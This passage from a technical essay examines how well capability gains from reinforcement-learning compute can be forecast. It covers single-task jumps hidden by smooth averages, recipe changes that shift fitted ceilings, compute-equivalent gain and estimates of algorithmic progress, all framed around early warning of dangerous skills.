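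The best available figure for RL compute relative to pretraining in 2026 is an informed guess. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord wrote in February that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, which implies that it was roughly 10% of pretraining compute. He thought companies could then afford another tenfold increase, since OpenAI had already used about ten times more compute for GPT-4.5. He also suggested that a balanced budget might give pretraining three times as much compute as RL. RL would then make up a quarter of training compute, close to the best shares that Shen and colleagues found for their larger chess models.

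Developers' own statements in 2026 reveal little about returns to RL compute. Meta claims smooth and predictable gains for Muse Spark but gives no total for its RL compute. In August, it announced Muse Spark 1.2, an update for coding. The announcement, quoted in Simon Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), says Meta "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and widened the range of training environments at the same time. Even with exact scores for both versions, an outsider could not tell which change helped more.

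In a post discussed in Ord's thread, OpenAI argues more broadly that more compute produces better models, which bring in revenue to pay for more compute, and shows compute and revenue both tripling each year. Ord accepted the numbers but doubted the explanation, suggesting that revenue growth may instead determine how much compute OpenAI can buy. He also noted that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its compute figure includes compute used to serve customers. The post is therefore no evidence about returns to RL.

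### The forecasts against the record to September 2026

Neither forecast has had a clean test. The closest thing to a common measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the best model's score rose from 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose by about 16 points a year. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The best models have therefore kept improving at about the same pace in the more than a year since Epoch AI's May 2025 analysis and the almost eleven months since Ord's October 2025 analysis.

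This counts against the strongest reading of both forecasts. Epoch AI thought that progress might slow after RL compute caught up with the frontier, perhaps within a year of May 2025, and the index shows no such slowdown by September 2026. But Epoch AI had only called a slowdown possible, and RL compute may not have caught up outside xAI. Ord's position is harder to test. By February 2026, he expected only "a bit of slowdown" that year and appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He also predicted that compute scaling would contribute about half as much to progress as it had since 2020, which could happen while total progress stayed fast.

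A steady rise in the index can't show how much of the progress came from RL compute, because many mixtures of causes produce the same total. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points. In a year when RL compute grows a hundredfold, it adds 8 points, and if longer answers and better pretraining, algorithms and tasks add 7, the index rises by 15. The next year, RL compute grows only fourfold and adds 2.4 points. If everything else adds 12.6, the index again rises by 15. The contribution of RL compute has fallen by more than two-thirds, even though the return to each tenfold increase hasn't changed.

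The index is also a limited test of RL because each new frontier model can differ from the last in its starting model, its recipe and the inference compute used to get its scores. Ord adds that RL works only for skills that developers can check automatically and care enough about to train heavily. He expects benchmarks to represent other abilities less well than they did before reasoning models. An index can therefore keep rising while progress slows on skills that no benchmark covers, and a dangerous skill can improve quickly without raising the average much.

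Developers, unlike outsiders, can measure the return to RL compute directly. They could train the same starting model with the same recipe and tasks at several levels of RL compute, then compare the versions on the dangerous skill at the same answer length. Meta says it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models to check its new pretraining recipe, but for RL its announcement includes only plots of Muse Spark's own training.

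## Tasks on which progress comes in jumps

A developer who tests a dangerous skill at several levels of RL compute gets a useful warning only if the skill improves gradually. Most published curves can't show whether a particular skill would, because they average scores over many tasks. An average can be smoother than the individual scores, as it was for Cheng and colleagues' five benchmarks. On a single task, the score can stay near zero for most of a run and then rise to almost 100% within two doublings of compute.

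### Ten tasks and their average

Suppose a model trains on ten tasks, each taking twice as much RL compute to learn as the one before. The model reaches a 50% pass rate on task 1 after 1,000 GPU-hours, on task 2 after 2,000, and so on up to task 10 after 512,000. Each task's pass rate follows the saturating formula, with a starting score of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and a steep exponent of 8.

| RL compute (thousand GPU-hours) | Average of ten tasks | Task 4 | Task 8 |
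|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 50% | 0% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 32 | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 64 | 65% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 128 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 256 | 85% | 100% | 99.6% |

The average gains 10 points with each doubling, so it follows a log-linear curve. A developer who fitted that curve up to 64,000 GPU-hours would correctly forecast the next two averages. But if task 8 were the dangerous one, the developer would have measured 0.4% on it at the end of the fit and 99.6% two doublings later. The developer could predict from the average that the model would soon learn another task, but not which one.

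*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a theory by Michaud et al. in which a model acquires separate skills one by one, starting with those that occur most often in training. Tasks do become learnable at different times in real models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) varied the amount of pretraining rather than RL compute, running 500 steps of RL on versions of the OLMo-2 model from different points in its pretraining. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, RL brought the model to 97.5% on a lookup task but only 8.5% on school mathematics problems.

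### Intrinsic performance in game-playing agents

Researchers first studied this problem in agents that learn games from scratch. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained agents of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. One of the video games is StarPilot, a shooter in which an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level.

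The usual measure, mean return, is the average number of points per game. In StarPilot it rose slowly with compute at first, then faster, because an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach 5 or 10 points but little more skill to reach 15 or 20. A curve fitted to the slow part would underestimate later returns.

Hilton and colleagues replaced mean return with intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to train an agent in the same family, of whatever size, to the same return. If a small, a medium and a large agent reach a return of 15 after 3, 2 and 5 units of compute, every agent in the family that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 2, however much compute it used.

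Reading this measure directly off the learning curves would take a very large number of runs, because the curves are noisy. The team instead assumed that intrinsic performance I follows a power law in the number of parameters N and the number of game interactions E:

I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec/E)^αE

The other letters are constants. They fitted the formula in three steps:

1. They chose trial values for the constants, which gave a value of I for every point on every learning curve.
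2. They found the increasing function f that best converted the measured returns into those values of I. They assumed nothing else about the shape of f.
3. They measured the remaining error, adjusted the constants, and repeated the process until the error stopped falling.

They left out at least the first 1/64 of training, because early data distorted the fit.

The new curve is smooth by definition, because an agent that makes the best possible use of some amount of compute has intrinsic performance equal to that compute. The best agents therefore lie on a straight line in every game. The unevenness moves into f, the conversion from returns to compute, which can only be fitted for returns that some agent has already reached. If the best agent so far scores 20, the law implies that a well-chosen run with ten times the compute will have ten times the intrinsic performance, but we can't tell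 from it whether that run will score 21 or 40. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Intrinsic performance is still useful for planning a run. The best model size grew as a power of compute, with exponents between 0.40 and 0.65 in the three video games and about 0.76 in Dota 2. Forecasters can also use the law to estimate how quickly a larger agent would reach a known score. For example, an infinitely wide StarPilot network would match the largest trained one after about half as many interactions.

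In two games, the team found an ordinary score that it could extrapolate. In CoinRun, an agent either collects a coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes followed a power law. Ten times as much compute cut the ratio by about 60% in easy mode and 67% in hard mode. But the team discarded early data in which the ratio was above 0.5, so the fit covered only agents that already succeeded on at least two-thirds of levels. Forecasts that can start only at that point would come too late to warn of a dangerous skill.

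### Predictable rankings and a switch of skills in Craftax

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues returned to StarPilot and added Craftax, a harder game of exploration and combat. They fitted power laws for the best batch size and learning rate. The best batch size grew with exponents of 0.39 in StarPilot and 0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate barely changed. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute used in the fit, the predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.0 in StarPilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings in their search, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 64.8.

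They then fitted a power law for model size and the Elo law described earlier, using runs from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted best model size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. The Elo forecasts compare with the results as follows:

| Environment | Extrapolation factor | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 |
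| Craftax | 10 | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 |
| StarPilot | 100 | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 100 | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 |

At a factor of 100, both runs reached only the level the law had predicted for a little under half their compute. The Craftax run still scored 54.0% of the maximum, while the best earlier published result was 20.6%, with far less data.

These are good forecasts by the standards of RL, but Elo only ranks agents against one another. In both games, ten times the compute produced an agent that would outscore the earlier one on roughly 80% of game instances. It could do so by destroying one more enemy or by using a skill the earlier agent lacked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has no direct connection to the underlying task, so a safety team could not use it to learn what the new agent can do.

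Agents in Craftax also showed a sudden change of skill. They earn rewards for defeating enemies and for entering a dungeon. On later levels, they must defeat eight enemies to unlock the next door. The door on the first level is always open but surrounded by stones, so fighting is easier to learn than getting in. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOP, agents of every size rarely managed to enter the dungeon. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they had learned to enter it, and they avoided fights on the way even though fights still earned rewards.

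This switch changed the ranking of model sizes. The larger of two agents did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a larger network, so a smaller one has the advantage because it can train on more gameplay with the same compute. They link the switch to ray interference, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

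Their case against scaling laws for arbitrary environments rests on this mechanism. When such a switch happens depends on the game's layout, on which rewards compete and perhaps on the learning algorithm, and total compute measures none of these. The evidence is thin, with one switch in one game with one algorithm, and they conclude only that a single universal law "may not apply". But their successful Elo law began at 10¹⁵ FLOP, above the switch, so it gives no evidence that a law fitted before a change of skill would hold after it.

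### A programming method learned after a long plateau

Language models can show a sharper jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems, to test whether RL can teach a model a method it previously could not use at all. "Grokking" is researchers' term for a sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

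The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, based on the 2010 browser game Manufactoria. The model must write a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, accepting only tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The team invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions in it during pretraining. There were 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, solved none of them even with 128 attempts per problem.

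The team tried three kinds of training:

- **Full-pass reward only.** The model earned 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. With no successes to learn from, training stagnated.
- **Partial credit only.** The reward was the share of tests passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test.
- **Partial credit, then full-pass reward.** After the warm-up, fewer than 1% of programs passed for about another 450 steps. The pass rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

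Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the plateau covered about 346,000 attempts. The team reports that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so the plateau lasted over a day. A curve fitted to the pass rate at any time during the plateau would have predicted almost no gain.

Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with Nvidia's Nemotron-14B on the same puzzles and with Qwen3-4B on other problem families. One family required programs that simulate bouncing balls. The starting model could already solve a few of these problems, so the team used the full-pass reward from the start. The pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. The model then also solved 60% to 70% of some problems that combined skills it had practised only separately. It had solved almost none of these before RL, so one jump can also bring abilities that were not trained directly.

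The model made no jump on a harder family called PREPEND, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Practice on related puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they shared the right structure. The model mastered HAS after first practising pattern matching, but reached only a low pass rate after practising on number-comparison puzzles that were about as hard.

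### Plateaus and jumps in 2026 experiments

Later teams have found similar behaviour on different tasks. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained Qwen models to multiply numbers of equal length, rewarding only exact answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers.

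The mixture of lengths determined whether progress was steady. When the training problems covered every length from three to nine digits, performance on each length rose sharply soon after performance on the one before it. When the mixture skipped lengths, performance on the next length stayed flat for a long time before rising, and on the longest it stayed at zero throughout.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of tasks that require L correct steps in a row. If the model performs each step correctly with probability Δ, its success rate is roughly Δ^L, and the learning signal is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ). At 90% accuracy per step, the model completes a 5-step task 59% of the time and a 45-step task 0.9% of the time. At 99%, the rates are 95% and 64%. A modest gain per step therefore looks like a jump on a long task. Training on short tasks can produce that gain,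 but they provide little signal once the model has mastered them. If the next task is much longer, progress then becomes very slow.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) studied jumps in small models trained from scratch on puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to switch tools. When the pretraining games rarely showed this switch, the results of RL were mostly all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules tested, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some.

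The team could predict the odds before training. A group of attempts at one puzzle teaches the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If p is the chance that a single attempt does so, a group of N attempts contains a winner with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. An expected number of about 10 gave a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch, about 35 gave even odds, and about 80 gave a nine-in-ten chance. This relationship held across 400 runs, but the number of groups needed varied with the algorithm and the model size.

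Some of these results would mislead a developer who relied on short runs. When the switch was so rare that no run learned it on the standard budget, RL made the model even less likely to try it. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

### How a smooth average can hide a dangerous skill

If a developer tracks 1,000 held-out tasks, 20 of them could go from never solved to always solved and raise the average by only 2 points. Khatri and colleagues found a 2-point margin between repeated runs of the same recipe, so the developer could mistake the change for normal variation, even if one of the 20 tasks tested the dangerous skill.

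Some dangerous skills are more likely than others to improve in jumps. An attack on a computer network may need many steps in a row to succeed, like the long tasks in Huang and colleagues' theory. A task may also depend on one unusual method, as the HAS puzzles did. A broader skill, such as finding common flaws in software, consists of many separate tasks that a model may learn at different times, so its average performance could rise quite smoothly. The developer should therefore be most cautious about forecasts for long or highly specific tasks.

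Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a strong pretrained model never solves. A large mixture can hide the jump on these problems, and can also delay it because the model encounters each one less often.

### Finer scoring and repeated attempts as early signs

Many jumps look more gradual under a different measure. A test that scores each step separately would show the rise from 90% to 99% in the example above well before the long task became reliable. Pass@k can also detect rare successes.

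*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) gives an example favourable to forecasting. On a set of analogy problems, the starting model solved about 10% with one attempt and about 65% with 128 attempts (pass@128). After RL, models trained with most recipes solved about 85% with one attempt. A developer who had measured pass@128 before RL would have known that the large gain was possible.

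In the ten-task example, pass@1024 on task 8 reaches 50% at about 51,000 GPU-hours, while pass@1 reaches it at 128,000. If compute doubles every four months, the difference gives about five months of extra warning. But pass@1024 also jumps, from under 2% at 32,000 GPU-hours to 98% at 64,000, so allowing repeated attempts makes the jump earlier but not gradual.

DELTA is a harder test. Pass@128 was zero before RL, so it gave no sign of the coming gain. Partial credit rose early on HAS but stalled long before the jump. It also rose and stalled on PREPEND, where no jump followed. Partial credit therefore indicated some improvement, but not whether or when the model would solve whole problems.

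In Craftax, scoring each achievement separately revealed a switch in skills that mean return hid. But agents rarely entered the dungeon at 10¹⁴ FLOP, and entering it was established at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Separate scores would therefore have given clear warning less than a threefold increase in compute before the skill was established.

Rare successes can also raise false alarms. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed individual mathematics problems that small Qwen and Llama models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Of the problems that the models solved at least once during training, about half showed no improvement. The researchers tried guaranteeing one correct attempt in every group of eight and, separately, raising the number of attempts per problem to 64. Neither change closed the gap between these problems and the ones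 that improved. Many of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning, which may explain why rewarding them taught the models little.

The same team noticed that performance on some of these problems improved sharply when training continued much longer, while scores on held-out problems fell. A task that appears unlearnable at the end of one run may therefore be learnable in a longer one.

Counting successful groups is the most promising of these early signs, because it accounts for both the starting model's success rate and the planned amount of training. In cases like DELTA, if the starting model never succeeds, the count is zero and correctly predicts no learning from the full-pass reward, but that prediction would be out of date after 100 steps of partial credit. A developer would first have to measure how many successful groups a full-size language model needs, and then recompute the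 count whenever the reward or the training tasks changed.

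## Changes to the training algorithm

A fitted curve describes one training recipe, so a change to the training algorithm can make every forecast based on that curve out of date. A new recipe can let the model reach the same ceiling with less RL compute. If it halves the midpoint of the saturating curve and leaves the other parameters unchanged, the model reaches every score with half the compute. With compute doubling every four months, the model crosses a dangerous threshold four months earlier than forecast. A new recipe can also raise the ceiling, which is harder to plan for because the model may then cross a threshold that the old curve would never have reached.

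### Changing one choice at a time

Khatri and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They started from a recipe close to GRPO and changed one choice at a time. For each change, they trained the 8B model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and fitted a new curve. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, uses the options that did better.

Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer produced one of the clearest gains, raising the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The processors that generate attempts and those that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and small mismatches distort that ratio. Before the change, a safety team worried about a score of 0.55 would have concluded that the model could never reach it.

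The loss function, which turns scores into updates, also affected the ceiling. The starting recipe used DAPO, a version of the GRPO loss that stops reinforcing a token in a successful attempt once its probability ratio passes a limit. CISPO keeps reinforcing the token but caps its weight. CISPO and a third loss function, GSPO, both had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO. Within DAPO, increasing the limit raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it, so changing this one setting changed the forecast.

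Some choices mattered less. Three ways of normalising the scores gave similar results. A schedule called PipelineRL, which sends each updated model to the generating processors immediately, mainly reduced idle processor time. The team classifies PipelineRL inconsistently, listing it in the abstract among the changes that affect only efficiency but in an appendix among the few that shift the ceiling.

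### Recipes that lead early and lose later

Increasing the batch from 768 attempts to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised it by the same amount. But each change also slowed the gains, moving the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000.

The table applies the published parameters to a model with an illustrative starting score of 20%.

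| RL compute (thousand GPU-hours) | Standard recipe | Larger batch | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.9% | 26.8% | 25.5% |
| 16 | 59.8% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| 50 | 60.9% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| 100 | 61.0% | 63.5% | 63.8% |

The standard recipe leads by more than 20 points at 4,000 GPU-hours, and the other recipes overtake it only at 40,000 to 45,000. A developer who chose a recipe from short trials would therefore keep the standard one, which has a lower ceiling. If the developer later switched to the larger batch, the model would reach 62%, a score above the old curve's ceiling, at about 57,000 GPU-hours.

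The early scores give little sign of this reversal, and neither does entropy, another common indicator. Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are, and some researchers use it to predict how much RL can improve a model. Khatri and colleagues found almost identical entropy for both batch sizes at each training step, even though the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks throughout.

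### Why the same changes mattered less in the combined recipe

The team then started from ScaleRL, changed one choice at a time back to its original setting, and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the fitted ceilings all fell within the 0.02 margin of error. Removing the precision fix, which had added 9 points, made little difference to the 8B model.

The remaining differences were mostly in efficiency. The exponent was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If the two curves had the same midpoint, CISPO would need 14% less compute than DAPO to reach 90% of the total gain and 27% less to reach 99%.

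Both sets of results can be right if the improvements overlap. The starting recipe combined imprecise arithmetic with a loss function that was sensitive to it. A small numerical error can push a token's ratio past DAPO's tight limit, whereas CISPO's cap is much looser. Fixing either problem would remove much of the damage. In the reverse experiments, the team removed only one fix at a time, so these runs could not show what would happen without both. The precision fix also helped the larger Scout model even within ScaleRL, so the overlap also depends on the model.

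This makes it hard to list in advance which changes raise the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, attributes movements of the ceiling to factors such as training data, the quality of the answer checker and the model's architecture, and links loss design and numerical precision more directly to efficiency. This division fits the reverse experiments but not the original ones, in which precision and the loss function moved the ceiling a long way.

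The original ceilings are also less certain than the reverse ones. With the earliest scores left out, a run of 4,000 GPU-hours gave only about 17 data points for the fit, so the value of 0.52 could be off by several hundredths.

### Why some recipes became unstable

Longer runs would have given better estimates, but many of the recipes failed when run for longer, often because the system cut off too many attempts at the length limit. Losing those attempts shrinks the effective batch, so each update is based on less data.

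Each fix alone only delayed the instability. Raising DAPO's limit to 0.26 extended stable training from about 3,500 GPU-hours to about 5,000, the precision fix extended it to about 6,000, and CISPO extended it to about 7,000. Only the combined recipe ran reliably to 16,000 GPU-hours and beyond. A larger batch also helped somewhat. With 2,048 attempts, the share of truncated answers occasionally approached 7%, but enough complete answers remained to keep training stable.

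Stability in a small model did not guarantee stability in a large one. GSPO sometimes diverged partway through training. With 8B models, the team could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but on Scout the instability returned after repeated restarts.

A collapse can therefore be falsely reassuring. A developer whose runs always fail at 3,500 GPU-hours might conclude that more RL compute is useless, then find that one correction to the algorithm lets runs use several times as much compute productively. The old runs contain no data beyond 3,500 GPU-hours from which to forecast those gains.

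### Compute-equivalent gain

To include better algorithms in a forecast, researchers often convert each improvement into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculated what they called the compute-equivalent gain as follows:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute plus the improvement.
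3. Estimate the compute C′ that would give p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the improvement helped as much as using five times the training compute would have. Some safety triggers depend on effective compute, which is the compute a developer actually uses multiplied by this gain.

Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that developers apply after pretraining, using results from other researchers' papers. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Their one-time training cost was typically below 1% of the cost of the original run.

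| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Rewarding that second model for judging each step | About 8 on mathematics | 0.001% | Unchanged |
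| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The estimate in the second row comes from a 6-billion-parameter model that used the technique and outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that did not. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train.

These are historical estimates for models that predate the reasoning era, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best. The gain can also vary with model size. A very high gain can simply mean that extra compute barely improved performance on that test. For one mathematics benchmark, a log-linear fit gave a gain of 1.2 million, which the team used as evidence that the fit was wrong.

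Compute-equivalent gain works badly when a change raises the ceiling. In the illustration above, the larger batch needs about 39,000 GPU-hours to reach 60% and the standard recipe needs about 17,000, so the gain is 0.44 and the larger batch looks worse. At 62%, the gain is infinite because the standard recipe would never reach that score. No single multiplier describes the change, and a developer who entered 0.44 into a forecast would be warned too late.

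### The gain from reasoning training

In August 2025, Epoch AI applied the same idea to reasoning training, the RL-based method that produced o1. It fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons longest, but o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o.

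The estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They also varied between tests. With its longest reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a gain four times higher on contest mathematics than on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning.

Epoch AI called several parts of its method suspicious. The curve rests on a handful of models, and some of the pairs are guesses, since o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The GPT models differ in algorithms as well as compute, which could make the estimate for reasoning too low. Reasoning models also do better partly because they write longer answers. Epoch AI estimated that about half of Claude's gain came from training and half from longer reasoning, but this split changes with the length limit.

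Even as a rough estimate, a ninefold gain matters for early warning because it equals about 19 months of growth in training compute, at the fourfold yearly rate that Epoch AI reported for the largest models in 2025. A forecast based on GPT-4o's predecessors would have missed this gain, because none of them used the method.

### New methods in 2026

More recent gains are smaller, but researchers have measured some of them more carefully. One method developers have added to RL is on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own attempts, and a fixed teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives it one score per attempt.

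In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy distillation (OPD) from a stronger teacher with GRPO at equal FLOP. By their accounting, distilling a 32B teacher into a 4B student takes 2.6 times as much compute per token as GRPO. Stronger outside teachers generally did not justify the extra compute. On programming problems, GRPO brought a 4B model to 46.4% with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while distillation from the 32B teacher peaked at 28.7% after more than a hundred times as much. GRPO also did better on training-type problems that the student had failed 32 times in a row and the teacher usually solved, where detailed feedback should have helped most. An outside teacher beat GRPO only on mathematics alone, and only with one attempt per problem.

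The result changed when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been through RL. Distillation then recovered the copy's mathematics score with a fiftieth of the compute GRPO had used. For a single skill, this doesn't reduce total compute, because the copy's RL run also counts. It helps when a developer wants one model with several skills. Liu and colleagues trained separate specialists in mathematics and programming, then merged them by distillation. Counting every stage, they matched a model trained on both subjects together with 42% less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times. With four subjects, they used 32% less compute, a gain of about 1.5 times. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, were trained with the same general approach.

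A 7B model called Olmo-3 scored 40% on mathematics after RL, but a student distilled from it reached 51%, a much larger gain than expected. Liu and colleagues do not know why. If the effect is real and general, a final distillation step that takes little compute could raise a model's performance well above the end of its RL curve.

Other teams report gains similar in size to the merging result. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a rule for dividing compute within RL on models of up to 8 billion parameters, then tested it on a 14B model with four times the largest compute in the fit. The new division beat two standard ones by 4.0 and 8.4 points, which the paper equates to a gain of 1.4 to 1.7. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cut the token compute of each distillation update to 61% by varying how much of an answer the teacher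 supervises. Programming scores held up, but scores on two mathematics tests fell moderately.

With RL compute doubling every four months, a method with a gain of 1.4 to 1.7 brings a threshold forward by two to three months. If the gains multiply, a developer who adopted several such methods in a year could lose most of a year's warning. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains are smaller than the product of the individual gains, but had too little data to test this.

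### Can the rate of progress be forecast?

A developer could assume a steady rate of algorithmic progress, rather than predict each new method, and add that rate to the growth in compute. Several estimates seem to support a rate of about three- to fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates that imply the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

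The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. One is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), infers a rate of about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so it does not measure training directly. The best-known direct estimate, as summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a rate of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 and cites a 2024 study, so it may be repeating the same estimate.

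Other methods give very different answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and gets about 1.6× per year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly developers reproduce a capability that already exists. Its data give 16× or 60× per year, depending on the averaging method, and its author expects about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1× to 300× per year across the literature and gives Ho's own best guess as 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

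The table shows how much warning the developer would have at each of these rates, assuming that the danger point is at eight times present effective compute and that the developer's actual compute grows fourfold a year. With no algorithmic progress, the developer would have 18 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 13.4 |
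| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 10.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Falling prices of open models | 3 | 10.0 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 6.8 |
| MIRI | Reproducing existing capabilities | 20 | 5.7 |

Applying any of these rates to RL is speculative. Ho notes that none of the estimates he reviewed fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it. Only his own guess tries to include those improvements.

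Progress is also less even than a yearly average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Ho reports that this gain grew with scale, with the Transformer 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A small trial can therefore understate how well a new method will work in a full-sized run, as it did for the larger batch in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

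Developers can narrow the range for their own models by running the old and new recipes on the same starting model at several levels of compute. But the comparison measures only methods they already have. A developer who had made this comparison carefully every month before o1 would have estimated recent progress well but seen no sign of a ninefold gain.

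## New reward sources and training environments

New training tasks can restart progress even if the algorithm and the starting model stay the same. The saturating formula describes one model trained on one set of tasks, so its ceiling depends partly on those tasks. A new reward source also changes what the vertical axis measures, so a pass rate on mathematics problems and a grade that a model assigns to medical advice can't be plotted on the same curve.

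*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that new training environments can restart gains that have stalled. The study began with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that its developers had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until its scores levelled off. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score over six benchmarks by 0.49 points. Training it instead for about 1,100 GPU-hours on 400 new kinds of task raised the average by 3.37 points, more than 20 times the gain per GPU-hour. Extrapolating from the original training run would have predicted almost no improvement.

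The new tasks may not explain all of the improvement, because the training program also made them harder as the model improved. The model was also small, but the result shows that a plateau can come from the task collection, while the model still has plenty of room to improve on other tasks.

### Answer keys and test suites

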